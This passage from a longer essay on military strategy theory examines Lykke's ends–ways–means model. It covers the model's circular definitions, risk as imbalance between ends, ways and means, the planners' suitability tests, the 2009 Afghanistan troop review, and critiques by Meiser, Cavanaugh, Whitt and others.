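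Some of the circularity is only in the wording. The phrase "military strategic concept" uses "strategic" to explain strategy, and Lykke never defined "strategic" for the senators, although he told them it was perhaps the most overused and misunderstood term in the defence vocabulary. Replacing the phrase with "course of action" removes that problem. In the article, Lykke also rejected equating concepts with strategies, but he did not argue for his position.

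Milevski describes two opposing views. Some theorists think that strategy is "way finding". For them, policy supplies the ends, tactics are the means, and strategy is only the ways. On this view, Lykke was wrong to count ends and means as parts of strategy. Others think that strategy is the full set of relationships among ends, ways and means. On this view, Lykke's definition isn't circular, because the course of action is only one part of strategy.

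Webb's definition is closer to the first, narrower view. He describes strategy as how an entity "connects objectives to operations", and treats both as external to strategy. His charge of circularity is therefore more convincing to readers who already share that definition. The choice between the two views is partly about words, but it also affects who has to fix an objective that is out of reach. On the narrow view the strategist has received a bad policy, while on the broad view the strategy itself is bad and the strategist has to say so.

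Lykke's claim that the model applies at every level suggests another solution to the circularity, though he never spelled it out. For a president, sending forces to the Gulf is one way among several, alongside diplomacy and economic pressure. For the general who receives the order, it is a military strategy with its own ends, ways and means. One of the general's ways is to hold troops in reserve, which the officer who commands the reserve must plan in turn. The same activity is a way at one level and a strategy at the level below. This repetition in the definition is harmless as long as it eventually reaches plain actions, such as loading a ship.

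Everyday speech encourages the confusion. Milevski points out that people have spoken of a strategy "of" targeted killing, "of" annihilation and "of" freedom, the last in a speech by President George W. Bush in London in 2003. The first is a method, the second a result and the third a political goal. He proposes using "strategy of" only for ways, "strategy with" for means and "strategy for" for ends. Lykke's Gulf example would then be a strategy of forward defence, with air and naval forces among others, for secure access to oil. An officer could say "a strategy of forward defence" without mistaking the concept for the whole strategy. Annihilation would no longer count as a way, because a general can choose how to fight but cannot simply choose the result.

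### Resources, fighting or power

Milevski thinks "means" may be the most controversial of the three terms, though it looks like the simplest. Strict followers of Clausewitz still insist that it refers to fighting, whereas for Lykke it refers to resources.

The choice changes what a strategist is responsible for. Milevski argues that if fighting is the means, the strategist probably commands the battle as well, as generals did in Clausewitz's day. If the means are resources instead, the strategist may have no authority over how they are created. Raoul Castex, a French naval theorist writing between the world wars, assigned the building of a fleet to naval policy and only its use to strategy. By that standard, Lykke's "force developmental strategy", which plans forces that do not yet exist, is not strategy.

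Each option also has a practical drawback. If the means are battles, a planner will find it hard to predict what they will accomplish, because their results vary so much. Counting resources is easier but can mislead, because a hundred tanks with trained crews and a hundred with raw recruits look the same in an inventory. As a compromise, Milevski suggests treating the means as kinds of power, such as land power, sea power and air power. Power here includes how a force organizes, trains and uses its resources, and its effects are somewhat more predictable than those of a single battle because of the physical limits of land, sea and air.

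This describes what armed forces bring to a war better than Lykke's list does, but it creates a new overlap in the equation. Milevski counts doctrine and tactics as part of power, but he also gives AirLand Battle, the Army's doctrine in the 1980s, as an example of a way. Anyone adding up the elements would count it twice. Lykke's narrower definition overlaps less with ways, but it leaves out much of what makes a force effective.

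### Questions or variables

The critics may have taken the equation more literally than Lykke did. Elkus (2014) writes in *Beyond Strategy as a Means to an End* that Lykke offered the elements to his students as "questions to be asked rather than variables to be plugged in", and that the American defence community later gave this simple teaching aid its "scientific" air. Elkus agrees that the literal equation fails. Physicists can use Einstein's equation to calculate an object's energy content from its mass, but nobody can find the "strategy content" of a plan by adding its ends, ways and means, because an objective, a method and a ship have no common unit.

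Some evidence supports this reading of Lykke. He explained ends and ways to the senators as the "what" and the "how", and he quoted General Goodpaster's version to them, which is effectively three questions. In the 2020 podcast, Lykke told his interviewers, Whitt and Mark Duckenfield, how he came up with the model. He described the stool at length and did not mention an equation. Still, he chose to print plus signs and an equals sign when a list would have done, so he is partly responsible for the literal reading.

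Several of the objections no longer apply if the terms are read as questions. A planner who has no answer to "how?" can see the gap, because there is no total to hide it. Planners also don't need a common unit or an estimate of how much each element matters. Part of Berkebile's point remains useful as advice to answer the questions together, since a new answer to one may spoil the others. Lykke's prose already treats the elements as affecting one another, though his equation does not.

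Webb's objection to balance still holds. An officer can name an objective, a concept and forces large enough to carry the concept out, and still fail, because answering the three questions doesn't require explaining why the action should produce the result. Lykke described ways as courses of action "designed to achieve the military objective", but a plan's design shows only what the planner intends. Some later critics would therefore define ways as a causal theory.

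"Ways" also remains vague when the model is read as a set of questions, and the vagueness may do more harm there than in an equation nobody could calculate. If "forward defence" counts as an answer to "how?", an officer can complete the exercise before deciding where the troops will stand or what they will do when the enemy arrives.

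## Risk as imbalance and the four moves that restore balance

The more the seat of Lykke's stool tilts, the greater the risk. A planner therefore assesses a strategy's risk by looking for a mismatch between ends, ways and means, such as an objective the forces cannot achieve or a concept that needs more aircraft than the country has.

The angle of the seat does not show how likely a strategy is to fail or how much would be lost if it did. Suppose two plans each have half the transport aircraft they need. One is meant to move supplies to an exercise and the other to rescue a surrounded garrison. The seat tilts equally for both, but the shortage would delay the supplies in the first case and may lead to thousands of deaths in the second.

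The stool's geometry also misleads because it doesn't show how large a shortage is relative to the need. A leg three inches short tilts the seat by the same angle whether the other legs are one foot long or three, but a commander who is 10,000 troops short is much worse off needing 20,000 than needing 100,000. Circumstances matter too, and Whitt, in her defence of the model in War Room, invited readers to picture the stool on a concrete floor and then in a muddy field.

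### Three kinds of mismatch

*Risk Management in Theatre Strategic and Operational Planning*, an article in the Australian Army's journal, argues that Lykke gave planners no clear guidance on how to identify, measure or reduce risk. It proposes comparing ends, ways and means in pairs.

| Mismatch | Name in the article | Historical example |
|---|---|---|
| Ends and means | Aspirational risk | Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, which aimed at more than its forces could achieve |
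| Ends and ways | Design risk | Athens's plan to raid the Spartan coast and avoid battle on land |
| Ways and means | Menu risk | France's alliances between the world wars, which required an army able to attack Germany |

"Menu" risk takes its name from ordering a dish one cannot afford. The pairs are more useful than a single angle because they point to different remedies. If Athens could win only by defeating Sparta on land, as the article argues, a larger fleet would not have saved the plan. France had the opposite problem. The historian Robert Doughty, whom the article quotes, found that France lacked the forces to protect its frontiers, help its eastern allies and defend its Mediterranean sea routes all at once.

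Means can also be too large for the ends, as in the American interventions in Grenada in 1983 and Panama in 1989. Spare forces attract extra tasks, and the objective may grow without anyone deciding to enlarge it, which is known as mission creep. Lykke's idea that a leg can be too long therefore makes some sense. But spare forces are also insurance, and a planner who cuts them to match the objective exactly will have no reserve if the estimate was wrong.

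The article adds the three mismatches together to get the total risk:

Risk = |Ends − Means| + |Ends − Ways| + |Ways − Means|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of each difference counts, not its direction. Scoring each element from 0 to 10, as before, shows how the formula behaves.

| Ends, ways, means (illustrative scores) | Ends and means | Ends and ways | Ways and means | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
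| 9, 9, 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| 9, 3, 9 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 9, 6, 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| 3, 9, 9 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 |

The total is the same every time because it equals twice the gap between the highest and lowest scores, whatever the middle score is. The separate columns are therefore more informative than their sum, but they do not identify the faulty element by themselves, because one low score produces two mismatches.

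According to a footnote in the article, the formula weights the three mismatches equally, ignores interactions between them and treats excess and shortage alike. The last assumption is the hardest to accept, because a government with modest aims and huge forces (3, 9, 9) gets the same risk score as one with huge aims and few forces (9, 9, 3).

For everyday planning, the article offers a points system instead. The planner lists factors that could narrow a gap, such as extra time, help from allies or money from another programme, and gives each one 1 point if it is likely, 0 if uncertain and −1 if unlikely. With ten factors, a total of 7 or more means almost no risk, and −7 or less means "dangerous" risk. The total reflects how likely the remedies are but not the size of the gap. A force one ship short with ten unlikely remedies scores −10, while a force a hundred ships short scores 7, or almost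 no risk, if it has seven likely remedies worth one ship each and three uncertain ones.

### What each move costs

Once planners find a mismatch, they can reduce the ends, change the ways or add means. An article in Military Strategy Magazine lists these moves with some scorn, as the adjustments people make to keep an equation balanced. The fourth option is to go ahead anyway and accept the risk, which strictly speaking does not restore balance. Whitt asked whether risk is a shim that steadies the stool or the empty space under a short leg. Accepting a risk leaves that space unfilled, even if the plan mentions the risk.

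A country that reduces its ends gives up something it wanted, and may also lose the trust of anyone who was relying on the original promise. In the Paris peace agreement of 1973, for instance, the United States settled for less than it had first sought from North Vietnam. A milder version is to postpone some objectives or pursue them one at a time, as American forces did when they crossed the Pacific island by island in the Second World War. But postponement can move the problem elsewhere. *Risk Management in Theatre Strategic and Operational Planning* credits Hitler with reducing risk when he put off invading Britain, because this released aircraft and troops for Russia and the Balkans. Yet it also treats the invasion of Russia as a clear case of overreach.

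Leaders can also reduce their stated ends without reducing their commitments. In Lykke's Gulf example, officers could have restored balance by removing the defence of the oil fields from their objectives. But Carter's public promise would still have stood, and if the oil fields were attacked, the military would have had to defend them without the forces to do so.

Mihara (2012), in *Strategy*, thought that America's senior officers were avoiding this kind of choice. General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had described strategy as balancing ends against ways and means. Mihara objected that Dempsey and his colleagues were choosing how and where the forces would operate, but not what to stop trying to achieve. He wanted national leaders to decide in advance in what order they would abandon their aims if resources ran short. His model was Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding, who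 in May 1940 advised against sending more of the Royal Air Force to defend France, because its first duty was to protect Britain. Dowding's advice reduced the commitment itself as well as its wording, and left France worse off.

Changing the ways can be the cheapest move financially, which is partly why Lykke favoured it for the Gulf. But forward defence would have needed the consent of governments in the region and would have put American troops within easier reach of an attack. Planners can also intensify an existing method, and the article on theatre planning cites the firebombing of Japan in 1945 as a way of closing the gap between ends and ways. A measure of imbalance does not account for what the bombing did to the people in the cities. The most common abuse of this move is to rename the old method, so that the plan changes but the troops do the same things as before.

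Increasing the means takes money and time, and diverts resources from other uses. Some of the article's examples are warnings. During the Second World War, Japan consumed the seed capital it would need for future means, and the German army on the Eastern Front took its supplies from the inhabitants of occupied land. Planners can also cheat by counting means that nobody has promised, such as an ally's troops or next year's budget.

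Some teachers would nonetheless have planners consider resources late. Marion (2022), in *The Marine Corps War College Strategy Primer*, advises students to design the best strategy first and apply the limits afterwards, so that they do not just rely on the tools they know. If the proposal is compelling enough, leaders can move resources to it or develop new ones. She admits that planners may then have to revise the plan to fit the limits, and that those in a hurry may need to start from the means. Her method protects against timid plans, but it tempts planners to treat every shortage as a reason for a larger budget.

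Accepting the risk requires nothing at first, so it is the easiest move to abuse. Marion allows it when planners cannot fully reduce a risk, but expects them to explain the specific implications to the person who decides. A president can judge a risk better after reading that the garrison may have to hold out for three weeks without resupply than after reading only that the risk is "moderate". Marion also wants planners to weigh the risk of doing nothing.

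### Tests for finding a mismatch

The stool gives planners no method for finding a mismatch, a gap that the suitability, feasibility and acceptability test partly fills. A strategy is suitable if it would achieve the end, feasible if the available means are enough for it, and acceptable if the result is worth what it would take to get it. In the Gulf case, a planner would ask whether keeping the Strait of Hormuz open would secure the oil, whether there were enough ships and aircraft, and whether the oil was worth risking war with the Soviet Union. The stool leaves out the last question, since a strategy can have three equal legs and still take more than its objective is worth.

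Yarger (2006), in *Strategic Theory for the 21st Century*, treats these criteria as limits on both strategy and planning. He describes strategy as a calculation of objectives, concepts and resources "within acceptable bounds of risk". Lykke insisted that the three legs "must be balanced". Yarger's wording is more realistic because he assumes that there will usually be a slight imbalance and that the planner must decide how much to tolerate.

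The Marine Corps War College's primer has five tests. For more on them, Marion refers readers to the 2018 joint doctrine note and the 2019 edition of the National War College's primer.

| Test | Elements examined | What the planner asks |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability | Ends and ways | Do the goals and methods serve national interests, and how will others react? |
| Desirability | Ends and means | Is the goal worth the expected cost? |
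| Feasibility | Means | Does the country have the right means, or can it develop them in time? |
| Acceptability | Ways | Is the action consistent with the nation's norms and values? |
| Sustainability | Time and means | Will the resources and public support last? |

Marion uses "acceptability" more narrowly than the three-part test does. In the test, it covers whether the strategy is worth its cost. Marion calls that desirability and reserves acceptability for questions of morality, law and national values. Two officers from different colleges could therefore agree that a plan is "acceptable" and mean different things.

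Unlike the stool, the sustainability test accounts for the possibility that a strategy balanced at the start will lose that balance as the public tires of it. Marion asks planners to consider whether a strategy could survive an election or a long stalemate. She expects support to fade mainly when people no longer think the goal is worth the sacrifice.

Marion's suitability test is less convincing. She calls it a formality for anyone who has followed the earlier steps, because the strategy will already rest on national interests. But a strategy can rest on national interests and still fail. She raises this problem partly by asking how other actors will respond, and more directly under feasibility, where she asks the planner to consider which action is likely to produce the desired reaction. A reader who takes "feasibility" in its ordinary sense of having enough resources could easily overlook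 it.

When a strategy fails one of the tests, Marion takes this as a sign that the planners missed a risk. Her remedies are the three moves that change the strategy: limiting the ends, increasing the means or modifying the ways. She then asks the planner to estimate how likely the risk is and how severe the result would be, which the angle of the seat cannot show. Nuclear retaliation would be catastrophic, but the overall risk may be low if an action is so limited that retaliation is very unlikely. A smaller harm may be unacceptable if it is almost certain.

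She also distinguishes risks to a strategy, which could make it fail, from risks the strategy creates, such as a retaliatory attack on a partner country. A strategy can succeed and still cause the second kind of harm. The stool mainly represents the first kind, although Lykke's verbal definition of risk, which mentions loss and damage, is broad enough to cover both.

The Joint Chiefs' manual on joint risk analysis takes a similar approach. It defines risk as the probability and consequence of an event that would harm something valued, and it has staffs rate both and combine them into a level of risk. Such ratings allow comparisons that the stool does not. Marion, for example, compares a 75 per cent chance of achieving 90 per cent of a strategy's aims with a 50 per cent chance of achieving 50 per cent. If failure achieves nothing, the first strategy achieves 67.5 per cent of its aims on average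 and the second 25 per cent. However, the 75 per cent is hard to justify and, unlike a count of aircraft, cannot be checked, because nobody can fight the same war a hundred times.

### The Afghanistan review of 2009

The Obama administration made all four moves when it reviewed its strategy for Afghanistan in 2009. That March, President Barack Obama had announced that the aim was to disrupt, dismantle and defeat al-Qaeda in Afghanistan and Pakistan and prevent its return. General Stanley McChrystal took command in Afghanistan in June. In an assessment dated 30 August, he called for a counterinsurgency campaign, in which troops protect the population while the government earns its support. He warned that unless the insurgents lost their momentum within twelve months, defeating them might no longer be possible.

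The end had grown. Defeating al-Qaeda, a terrorist group, had come to include defeating the Taliban, an insurgency with support across much of the country. The United States had about 68,000 troops there by the autumn. McChrystal wrote that the most urgent need was a change of strategy and that to concentrate on resources would miss the point, but his strategy needed more troops. He offered three options:

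- about 80,000 more (some accounts give 85,000), for a stronger counterinsurgency campaign across the country;
- 40,000 more, the number he recommended;
- about 10,000 more, mainly to train Afghan forces.

Obama announced at West Point on 1 December that he would send 30,000 more troops and begin withdrawing forces in July 2011. Defense Secretary Robert Gates could add up to 10 per cent, or 3,000 troops, and NATO allies pledged about 7,000. Together these could bring the total to the 40,000 McChrystal had recommended, but they were not equivalent to 40,000 Americans because several allied governments restricted where and how their troops could fight.

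| Move | What the administration did |
|---|---|
| Reduce the ends | Kept the aim of defeating al-Qaeda, but now sought only to reverse the Taliban's momentum and prevent it from overthrowing the government |
| Change the ways | Concentrated on important population centres and planned to hand over to Afghan forces sooner |
| Add means | Sent 30,000 troops, with up to 3,000 more, and obtained pledges from allies |
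| Accept risk | Set a date to begin withdrawing before anyone knew whether Afghan forces would be ready |

These moves narrowed the gap but did not close it. The administration had dropped the goal of defeating the Taliban everywhere, and it declined to commit to the 400,000 Afghan soldiers and police that McChrystal wanted. But American troops could leave safely only if an Afghan army and government could hold off the Taliban without them. Building those institutions had been the slowest and most difficult part of the original task, and it still had to be done, so in this respect the administration had reduced its stated goal more than the actual work.

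The withdrawal date also limited what the additional troops could do. Time is one of a strategy's means, so Obama increased one resource while limiting another. He argued that an open-ended commitment would remove any urgency from the work with the Afghan government, and he let conditions determine the pace of withdrawal. The date was a reasonable way to limit the cost, but it left commanders little time at full strength. American troop numbers peaked at about 100,000. In June 2011 Obama announced that 10,000 troops would leave by the end of the year and 33,000 in all by the following summer. The last of the additional troops left in September 2012.

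### When the beliefs are wrong

The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021. Two later presidents had changed the policy by then, so the collapse isn't a clean test of the 2009 decision. Whether it would have been enough for Obama to send all 80,000 troops and set no withdrawal date depends on what effect the troops would have had, which the stool model does not cover.

Meiser (2024) addresses this kind of failure in *Bringing a Method to the Strategy Madness*. He thinks the source of risk is "almost always a misunderstanding of causal effects", though some strategists see risk as a mismatch between goals and resources. Strategists expect an action to produce a certain result, and they are wrong. He grants that they sometimes lack the resources to carry out the action in full, but he argues that even with enough resources, their uncertainty about its effects would still put the strategy at risk.

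The 2009 plan relied on a chain of such effects. Extra troops would drive insurgents out of a district, security would let officials provide services and justice, people would come to support the government, and Afghan forces would then keep the district safe. Karl Eikenberry, the American ambassador in Kabul and a retired general, doubted that these effects would follow. In cables to Washington in November 2009, he wrote that President Hamid Karzai was not an adequate strategic partner and warned that sending more troops would make the Afghans more dependent on the United States. If he was right about dependence, the largest of McChrystal's options could have done the most harm.

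Later evidence supports part of his case. In 2018 the US government's Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction found that gains in Afghan districts rarely outlasted the presence of coalition troops and civilians. Soldiers cleared many of the districts, but lasting government control usually did not follow. Supporters of counterinsurgency can reply that the troops left too soon. The relapses cannot settle this dispute, because either too little time or a mistaken belief about how people come to support a government could explain them.

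Meiser's own Afghan example is the 2021 withdrawal. He says the Biden administration believed that leaving quickly would keep American casualties low and not immediately affect Afghanistan's stability. By Lykke's standard the strategy was close to balanced, since its aim was modest, its course of action was simple, and the United States had ample forces to carry it out. The belief about stability was wrong. Meiser argues that if officials had considered beforehand how the plan might fail, they could have slowed the withdrawal, given more support to the Afghan forces or evacuated people faster. These remedies change the ways and the means, so someone who discovers a mistaken belief still has to choose among Lykke's moves to correct the plan.

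The word "almost" also leaves unclear how often plain shortages matter. Meiser offers no count of failed strategies to support it, and some failures look like ordinary imbalance. In the Ardennes offensive of December 1944, German forces overwhelmed the Allied defenders at first but could not replace their losses. Lykke's doubts about the Gulf also concerned shortages. The United States could have too few transport aircraft even if everyone understood what the aircraft do. Planners can find such shortages fairly easily before a war begins, but they may need years to learn whether a foreign population will support its government.

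But even a simple count depends on some belief about effects. A planner who says a plan is 10,000 troops short must already have an idea of how many troops it takes to secure a district and what will happen once it is secure. McChrystal's figures rested on judgments of this kind. If Eikenberry was right, adding troops increased the means on paper but made it harder for the Afghan government to manage without them.

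## The argument that the formula produces checklists

In *Ends+Ways+Means=(Bad) Strategy*, published in the winter of 2016–17, Meiser blamed the ends–ways–means model itself for distracting planners from causes, and in 2024 he wrote about how causes are misjudged. The earlier article appeared in Parameters, the War College journal that had turned down Lykke's article about 35 years before. Readers have downloaded Meiser's article nearly 24,000 times.

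Meiser granted that the model has "some value" but wrote that it "has become a crutch undermining creative and effective strategic thinking". He argued that planners who have learned that strategy equals ends plus ways plus means treat the terms as three boxes to fill in. The means are the easiest to fill in, because anyone can count troops, aircraft and money, so planners focus on whether they have enough of them. Strategy becomes what Meiser calls "a problem of ends-means congruence". Planners reduce the ways to a description of how to share out the resources, and don't ask why using those resources should bring success.

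Suppose a general has to make a lawless province safe. The end is a secure province, the way is training the local police, and the means are 2,000 instructors and $500 million. The staff might spend weeks working out that the police academies need 2,400 instructors, and then find the other 400. The plan would then have enough means for its chosen way. But if the inhabitants fear the police more than the bandits, a larger and better-trained police force could make the province more dangerous, and the general would not have learned this from the staff's work.

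Lykke's article only partly fits the description of ends, ways and means as separate boxes, since it treats each element as limiting the others. Its image of a three-legged stool doesn't single out resources either. Whitt, replying to the model's critics in War Room, asked whether the "means" leg is the only one that can be too short. Meiser's claim about attention is more plausible as a claim about people than about the model. Officers have staffs, budgets and databases for counting things, but far less help predicting how a foreign population will behave.

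The Afghanistan review of 2009 shows how this can happen. Officials and journalists identified the options by their troop numbers. In his West Point speech, Obama called the additional troops "the resources that we need to seize the initiative". According to an article in Military Strategy Magazine, he implied that he had matched means to ends. Yet Ambassador Eikenberry did ask in his cables how success would come about. The president and his advisers heard his objection and went ahead, so the case supports Meiser on where attention goes but not on whether anyone asks that question.

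Teachers of the model also address the causal question, in the suitability part of the test that the War College taught alongside the stool. Meiser's complaint still applies in a narrower form, because a planner can answer "yes" and move on. In the example of the province, the staff could call police training suitable because police forces generally reduce crime, without considering this particular force.

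### The exchange in Parameters

Meiser later recalled that the article drew ad hominem attacks and that former colleagues compared it to *The Anarchist Cookbook*, a manual that includes instructions for making explosives. In spring 2017, *Parameters* printed "A Dialogue on Strategy", with contributions from Gregory Miller, Chris Rogers, Francis Park, William Owen and Meiser.

*Modern Errors in Discussions on Strategy* (Owen, 2017) starts from Clausewitz's definition of strategy as the use of engagements for the objects of the war. For Owen, strategy connects the outcome of the fighting to the political purpose. He and Meiser therefore agree that the connection matters most, though Owen's definition is tied to combat. A list of objectives and resources would not meet his standard because it leaves out what the battles are supposed to accomplish.

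Miller, who teaches at the Air Command and Staff College, is closer to Lykke. In *Evaluating Strategies*, Miller (2020) defines strategy as a blueprint for using one's resources to achieve desired outcomes, based on an understanding of the environment and of what other actors want and plan. He calls the ends–ways–means model "overly simplistic" but adds that all models are. He thinks a strategy must balance ends, ways and means to be practicable, but needs more than balance to succeed.

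Miller proposes six criteria for judging a strategy before anyone carries it out. It should be:

- balanced in its ends, ways and means;
- aware of the environment and of other actors;
- candid about risk, including the risk of doing nothing;
- parsimonious, relying on as few assumptions as possible;
- elegant, meaning clear to those who approve it and those who execute it;
- creative and able to change.

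Only the criterion of balance comes from Lykke's model. The criterion about assumptions best answers Meiser's objection, because Miller wants strategists to state their assumptions and then ask how the strategy would have to change if one were false. In the province example, someone would have to write down "the inhabitants will trust the police" and prepare a different plan in case they don't. Miller admits that strategists rarely do this, since it takes effort and they are short of time.

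His remedy is also a list. He puts 19 questions under the six headings, and a hurried officer could tick off all of them as thoughtlessly as the original three. The longer list makes it harder to forget the opponent or the assumptions, but it can't make anyone think carefully about the answers.

### What Rumelt means by bad strategy

Richard Rumelt, a professor of business strategy, had already described plans that look complete but do not explain how they would work. In an article for McKinsey Quarterly, he recalled advising Chad Logan, the head of a graphic-arts company, on a "20/20" plan to increase sales by 20 per cent a year and reach profit margins of at least 20 per cent. Rumelt asked what had to happen for the company to meet these targets. Logan, a former football player, replied that winning requires the will to win. Rumelt explained that such a jump usually depends on a particular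 strength or on a change in the industry that creates opportunities, and asked what the "point of leverage" was. Logan responded by reading him a passage from Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric.

Rumelt identifies four marks of bad strategy. Naming and matching ends, ways and means would expose some of them.

| Mark of bad strategy | What it looks like | Would the ends–ways–means model expose it? |
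|---|---|---|
| Failure to face the problem | The plan never identifies the main obstacle | No, because the model has no place for the obstacle |
| Mistaking goals for strategy | Targets with no account of how to reach them | Yes, because the ways are missing |
| Bad strategic objectives | A long, unranked list of tasks, or aims that nobody knows how to achieve | Often, once someone adds up what the list would require |
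| Fluff | Grand language that restates the obvious | Only if the reader insists on plain answers |

Logan's plan had an end but no way, so it would have failed Lykke's most basic check. Logan's error was to skip the formula, and even a planner who applied it mechanically would have noticed the gap. Rumelt also takes resources into account, since his own tests for corporate strategy, as Miller lists them, include whether the strategy overtaxes the company's resources.

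Rumelt's example of failing to face the problem supports Meiser's case better. In 1979 the farm-machinery maker International Harvester had a thick corporate plan that covered each of its divisions and set targets for market share and cost cuts. The plan did not address the company's inefficient factories or its bad relations with its workers. A six-month strike began that year, and the company nearly collapsed. An officer could have found ends, ways and means in every chapter of the plan, and might even have judged them balanced.

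Meiser's later examples resemble Logan's plan more than Harvester's. *The Strategy Delusion*, by Meiser and Nath, cites a comment by the defence scholar Kori Schake as a case of "strategic malpractice". Critics had said that the first Trump administration had no strategy for the Middle East, and Schake replied that its strategy was to limit American involvement and push responsibility for outcomes in the region back onto others. Meiser and Nath are right that this doesn't explain why the result would be good for the United States. But it doesn't mention resources either, and an officer trained by Lykke would have asked what the administration was trying to achieve and with what resources. Strategists evidently leave out the causal explanation even when they aren't using the formula.

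### Cavanaugh's four charges

Major M. L. Cavanaugh, an Army strategist, took up Meiser's argument in 2017 in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He began with a senior officer who read his draft strategy, looked disappointed and told him to explain the "ends, ways, means analysis" more clearly. Cavanaugh grudgingly put the formula in. He made four charges against the model:

- it is too formulaic;
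- its "ends" never really end;
- it minimises the adversary;
- American strategy has been "unremarkable at best" since the model spread.

The two in the middle concern opponents and changing goals, which need separate treatment. The other two bear directly on checklists.

Cavanaugh contrasted strategy with planning to show that strategy does not fit into an equation. A planner can calculate that getting a tank to Timbuktu will take, say, 500 gallons of fuel, because the relation between distance and fuel is known and stable. There is no such relation between the number of rifles and people's sense of security, and more weapons can leave people feeling less secure. Cavanaugh would therefore stop using the model to make strategy but keep it as a check on whether the means are enough for the end.

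Cavanaugh concedes a good deal here, because Lykke wanted officers to notice when they had too few ships for the Gulf, and Cavanaugh would still use the model for that. They disagree about what happens in the staff room, where a senior officer may treat the presence of the three headings as proof that a document is a strategy. Whitt fairly noted that Cavanaugh never describes the draft that the officer in the anecdote rejected. The officer may have wanted a ritual, or the draft may not have made its aim clear, in which case the request was good editing.

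Other testimony suggests that the ritual is common. Modern War Institute's *Beyond Ends, Ways, and Means* reports an "all too widespread consensus", from junior officers to the most senior, that such an analysis is a sufficient answer to the question "So, what's your strategy?" It accepts that the answer is sometimes sufficient, as in a known humanitarian crisis. That fits Cavanaugh's distinction, since relief workers already understand how food and clean water keep people alive, and the difficulty is delivering enough in time.

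Cavanaugh thinks the formula has lasted because armed forces prefer planning for certainty to strategising for uncertainty, and officers hurry through "that ends-ways-means stuff" to get to matters such as supply. If he is right, the armed forces would have picked a tidy formula whoever wrote it, and would have turned a subtler one into a form to fill in. Elkus, in Military Strategy Magazine, likewise blamed the American defence community more than Lykke. On this account, the formula may reinforce the preference for certainty, but abolishing it would not remove that preference.

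### The record since 1989

Cavanaugh based his charge about performance on the work of the historian Richard Kohn, who wrote in 2009 of a "withering of strategy" in the armed forces since the Cold War. Kohn cited the incomplete result of the 1991 Gulf War, the withdrawal from Somalia after American deaths there, and the campaigns in Iraq and Afghanistan, which began well and turned into long guerrilla wars. Cavanaugh acknowledged that correlation is not causation, but found it "curious" that these disappointments coincided with the use of Lykke's equation.

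Whitt answered that he had relied too heavily on a single metaphor and had drawn a faulty inference about causes. She set out his reasoning as a syllogism: militaries need good war colleges to be good at strategy, the US Army is bad at strategy, so the War College is bad. She misnamed this fallacy "affirming the consequent" (it is denying the antecedent), but she identified the error correctly. Even if a good war college is necessary for good strategy, it isn't sufficient, so an army with a good college can still do badly for other reasons.

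The syllogism does not quite match Cavanaugh's argument. He mentioned that the War College had taught and promoted the formula, but he was criticizing the formula and never concluded that the college was bad. Whitt's stronger objection is that he left out rival explanations. She named domestic politics, relations between civilian leaders and officers, the cultures of the services, how they commission officers, and the international system. Any of these could have produced the same run of disappointing wars.

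The timing also gives Cavanaugh's argument little support. The United States fought in Vietnam before Lykke had begun teaching strategy, so a poor result was possible without his model. The War College had adopted it by 1981, and the Cold War then ended on terms very favourable to Washington, though nobody credits the model with that. A critic who counts Somalia against it should explain why the Soviet collapse doesn't count in its favour.

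Miller makes the more basic argument that a failed strategy was not necessarily bad, because chance can upset a sound plan and a good strategy can lose to a stronger state or a better strategy. Bad strategies also succeed, through luck, sheer strength or an opponent's worse strategy. Analysts don't always agree on what counts as success, either. They often praise containment, the American policy of limiting Soviet expansion, because the Soviet Union lost the Cold War, but Miller asks whether another strategy might have ended the conflict sooner or with fewer deaths.

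Miller's argument undermines Kohn's list as a measure of strategic quality. The list includes the Gulf War, although the coalition achieved its declared aim of driving Iraq out of Kuwait. Calling that result incomplete means judging it by a larger aim, such as removing Saddam Hussein, that President George H. W. Bush had decided not to pursue. One failure proves little, but Miller's reasoning is weaker when a country with far more power than its opponents fails repeatedly. Luck then becomes a less convincing excuse, and it is reasonable to look for faults in how that country makes strategy.

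In *Strategy, National Interests, and Means to an End*, Lieutenant Colonel Stephen Sklenka reviewed the American interventions of the 1990s and the Iraq war and concluded that the United States had repeatedly been unable or unwilling to connect its ends with appropriate means. This is nearly the opposite of Meiser's diagnosis that strategists are preoccupied with matching means to ends. Mezzell and Hutto's criticism of the 2019 doctrine note puts them on Sklenka's side.

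The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a strong example for Sklenka. A month before it began, General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, told senators that occupying the country would take several hundred thousand soldiers. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, publicly dismissed the estimate, and the United States went in with far fewer. Shinseki had compared the means with the end and reported a shortage, but civilian leaders overruled him, partly because they held mistaken beliefs about causes, such as that Iraqi ministries and police would keep working once Saddam had gone. Both diagnoses therefore apply, but it would be odd to blame the war on a habit of counting troops when the people in charge rejected the count.

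In Military Strategy Magazine in 2012, Mihara blamed the way officers understand their duty to civilian leaders. He argued that senior officers' commitment to proper civil–military relations had absolved them of responsibility for advising on "what is within the realm of the possible". Officers who leave the ends entirely to politicians have only ways and means left to discuss. They would produce the resource-centred plans that Meiser describes even if nobody had taught them the formula.

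### The American strategies of 2025 and 2026

Two recent documents make a useful test because their writers had years of this criticism to draw on. The White House published its National Security Strategy in late 2025, and the Pentagon followed in January 2026 with a National Defense Strategy, which turns the president's priorities into tasks for the armed forces.

The White House document follows Lykke's pattern almost exactly. It defines a strategy as a realistic plan that explains "the essential connection between ends and means", and it has separate parts on what the United States should want, what means it has, and how to connect the two. It also criticises American strategies since the Cold War as "laundry lists of wishes or desired end states". Lykke had complained of laundry lists too, and in 2017 Whitt had similarly found the national strategies of the time heavy on wishes and on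 references to the instruments of power, but very weak on the relation between the two.

The section on means comes closer than anything else in either document to filling in a box on a checklist. It lists assets such as the size of the American economy, the dollar's place in world finance, the armed forces, a network of alliances, favourable geography and the courage of the American people. These are real advantages, but the list doesn't show how much of each would go to any particular aim. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the country has enough for everything in the chapters that follow, and the list would not satisfy even a strict follower of Lykke.

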